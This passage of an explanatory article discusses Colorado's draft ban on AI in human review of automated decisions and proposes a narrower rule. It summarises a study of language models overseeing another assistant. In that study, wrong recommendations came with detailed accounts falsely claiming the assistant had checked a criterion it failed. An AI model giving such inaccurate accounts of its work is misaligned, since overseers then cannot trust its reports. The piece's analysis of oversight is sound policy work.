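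The strongest objection to testing first is delay. If the existing staff make many mistakes, every month spent testing a better system means more wrong decisions. That is a reason to compare the new process with the old one rather than with perfection, but not to skip the comparison. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to describe their human oversight before they first use a high-risk system. Such a description is a start, but it doesn't show that the oversight works, since Cigna could have described its doctors' role too.

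### Why Colorado bans AI from the review

Reviewers who are short of time might reasonably want a computer's help. Colorado's August draft forbids such help without giving a reason, and Staney quotes the adopted rules as providing that AI "may not assist" in the review.

There are several possible reasons to ban reviewers from using AI. Someone who asks for a human review has usually just received an unfavorable automated decision, and won't feel heard if a second system reviews her case. That system may also repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if it uses the same incomplete record. A reviewer who relies on an AI assistant to assess an AI system's advice could end up rubber-stamping both. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a partial one, because an inspector only has to find out whether the reviewer used AI, not how much it influenced her.

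The scope of the ban is less clear. The draft applies it to "ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a decision, but exempts incidental and clerical uses. Searching a file for the word "investigation" probably remains legal. A program that ranks 300 documents by their relevance to the appeal is much more likely to be banned, because its ranking guides what the reviewer reads.

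The draft is also somewhat inconsistent. It allows a deployer to repair a malfunctioning system and run it again as part of a meaningful human review. The repaired system then produces the new outcome, which goes beyond assisting the reviewer. The department presumably meant to keep AI out of the reviewer's own judgement, not to prevent a corrected calculation.

### What an AI assistant could do

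Reviewers most need AI help when the file is long. A patient's medical record might run to 400 pages, or about 120,000 words, which would take more than eight hours to read. A reviewer with 90 minutes will miss most of it, but an AI tool could list every passage that mentions the disputed injury, with a link to the page. It could also translate a letter, add up 26 payslips, or flag two dates that can't both be right. Banning such help may protect the principle of human review but cause the patient to lose because the reviewer missed a relevant page.

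Reviewers could come to rely on the list. Radiologists found fewer cancers when an AI system had missed them, and a reviewer may likewise assume that a passage isn't there because the tool didn't list it. She should read the person's letter and the central documents before she opens the list.

Asking AI for a verdict is riskier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another assistant's work. Each task began with a request, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, extracts from customer reviews and a recommendation that met either all the criteria or all but one. It then had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked, from no account to a detailed one. When the recommendation was wrong,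 the detailed account falsely claimed that the assistant had verified the criterion it failed to meet.

The detailed accounts didn't mislead the overseeing models, which rejected 99.3 per cent of the wrong recommendations when there was no account and all of them when the account was most detailed. In 98 per cent of these rejections, the models also named the criterion that the recommendation had broken.

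Across all five models, each step towards a more detailed account raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44 per cent, so three steps roughly tripled them. In the most affected model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the accounts became more detailed. The longer accounts contained more claims, and some of the models seem to have treated claims they couldn't confirm as false.

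Suppose an office had used that model to assess 1,000 contested refusals, of which 400 were wrong. Given no account of the original decision, the model would have recommended reversing about 750. Given a long and careful account, it would have recommended reversing about 975, which is close to approving every applicant. If the original decisions had been approvals, the same tendency to reverse would have led the model to recommend rejecting hundreds of people who qualified.

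The way the evidence was presented caused part of the problem. In half of the tests, the extracts didn't identify which restaurant they described, and the models cited this difficulty in about 60 per cent of their wrongful rejections in those tests. Labelling the extracts greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but some models still made them, and made more as the accounts grew longer. A landlord's summary that lists "three noise complaints" without the flat numbers could confuse a person or a model in the same way.

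The results varied a great deal between models. The three with openly available weights accounted for most of the effect, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude barely changed. The study therefore shows that an office has to test the particular model it plans to use and count the correct decisions that model rejects. It doesn't rule out using AI to oversee AI. The near-perfect detection of errors also calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues always gave the overseer the evidence of the error. The Colorado tenant's first file lacked the findings that cleared her, so no model could have quoted them.

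A narrower rule than Colorado's could let AI find and organise evidence but forbid it to recommend an outcome. The reviewer would record her provisional view first, and the tool would then show her the passages that count most against it. The deployer would log what the tool showed her and tell the person contesting the decision that she had used it. This rule would be harder to enforce than a ban, since choosing which passages to show is already a kind of judgement. Colorado's ban doesn't apply to first-line review, so a deployer there can still use such a tool to find the missing document before anyone has to appeal.
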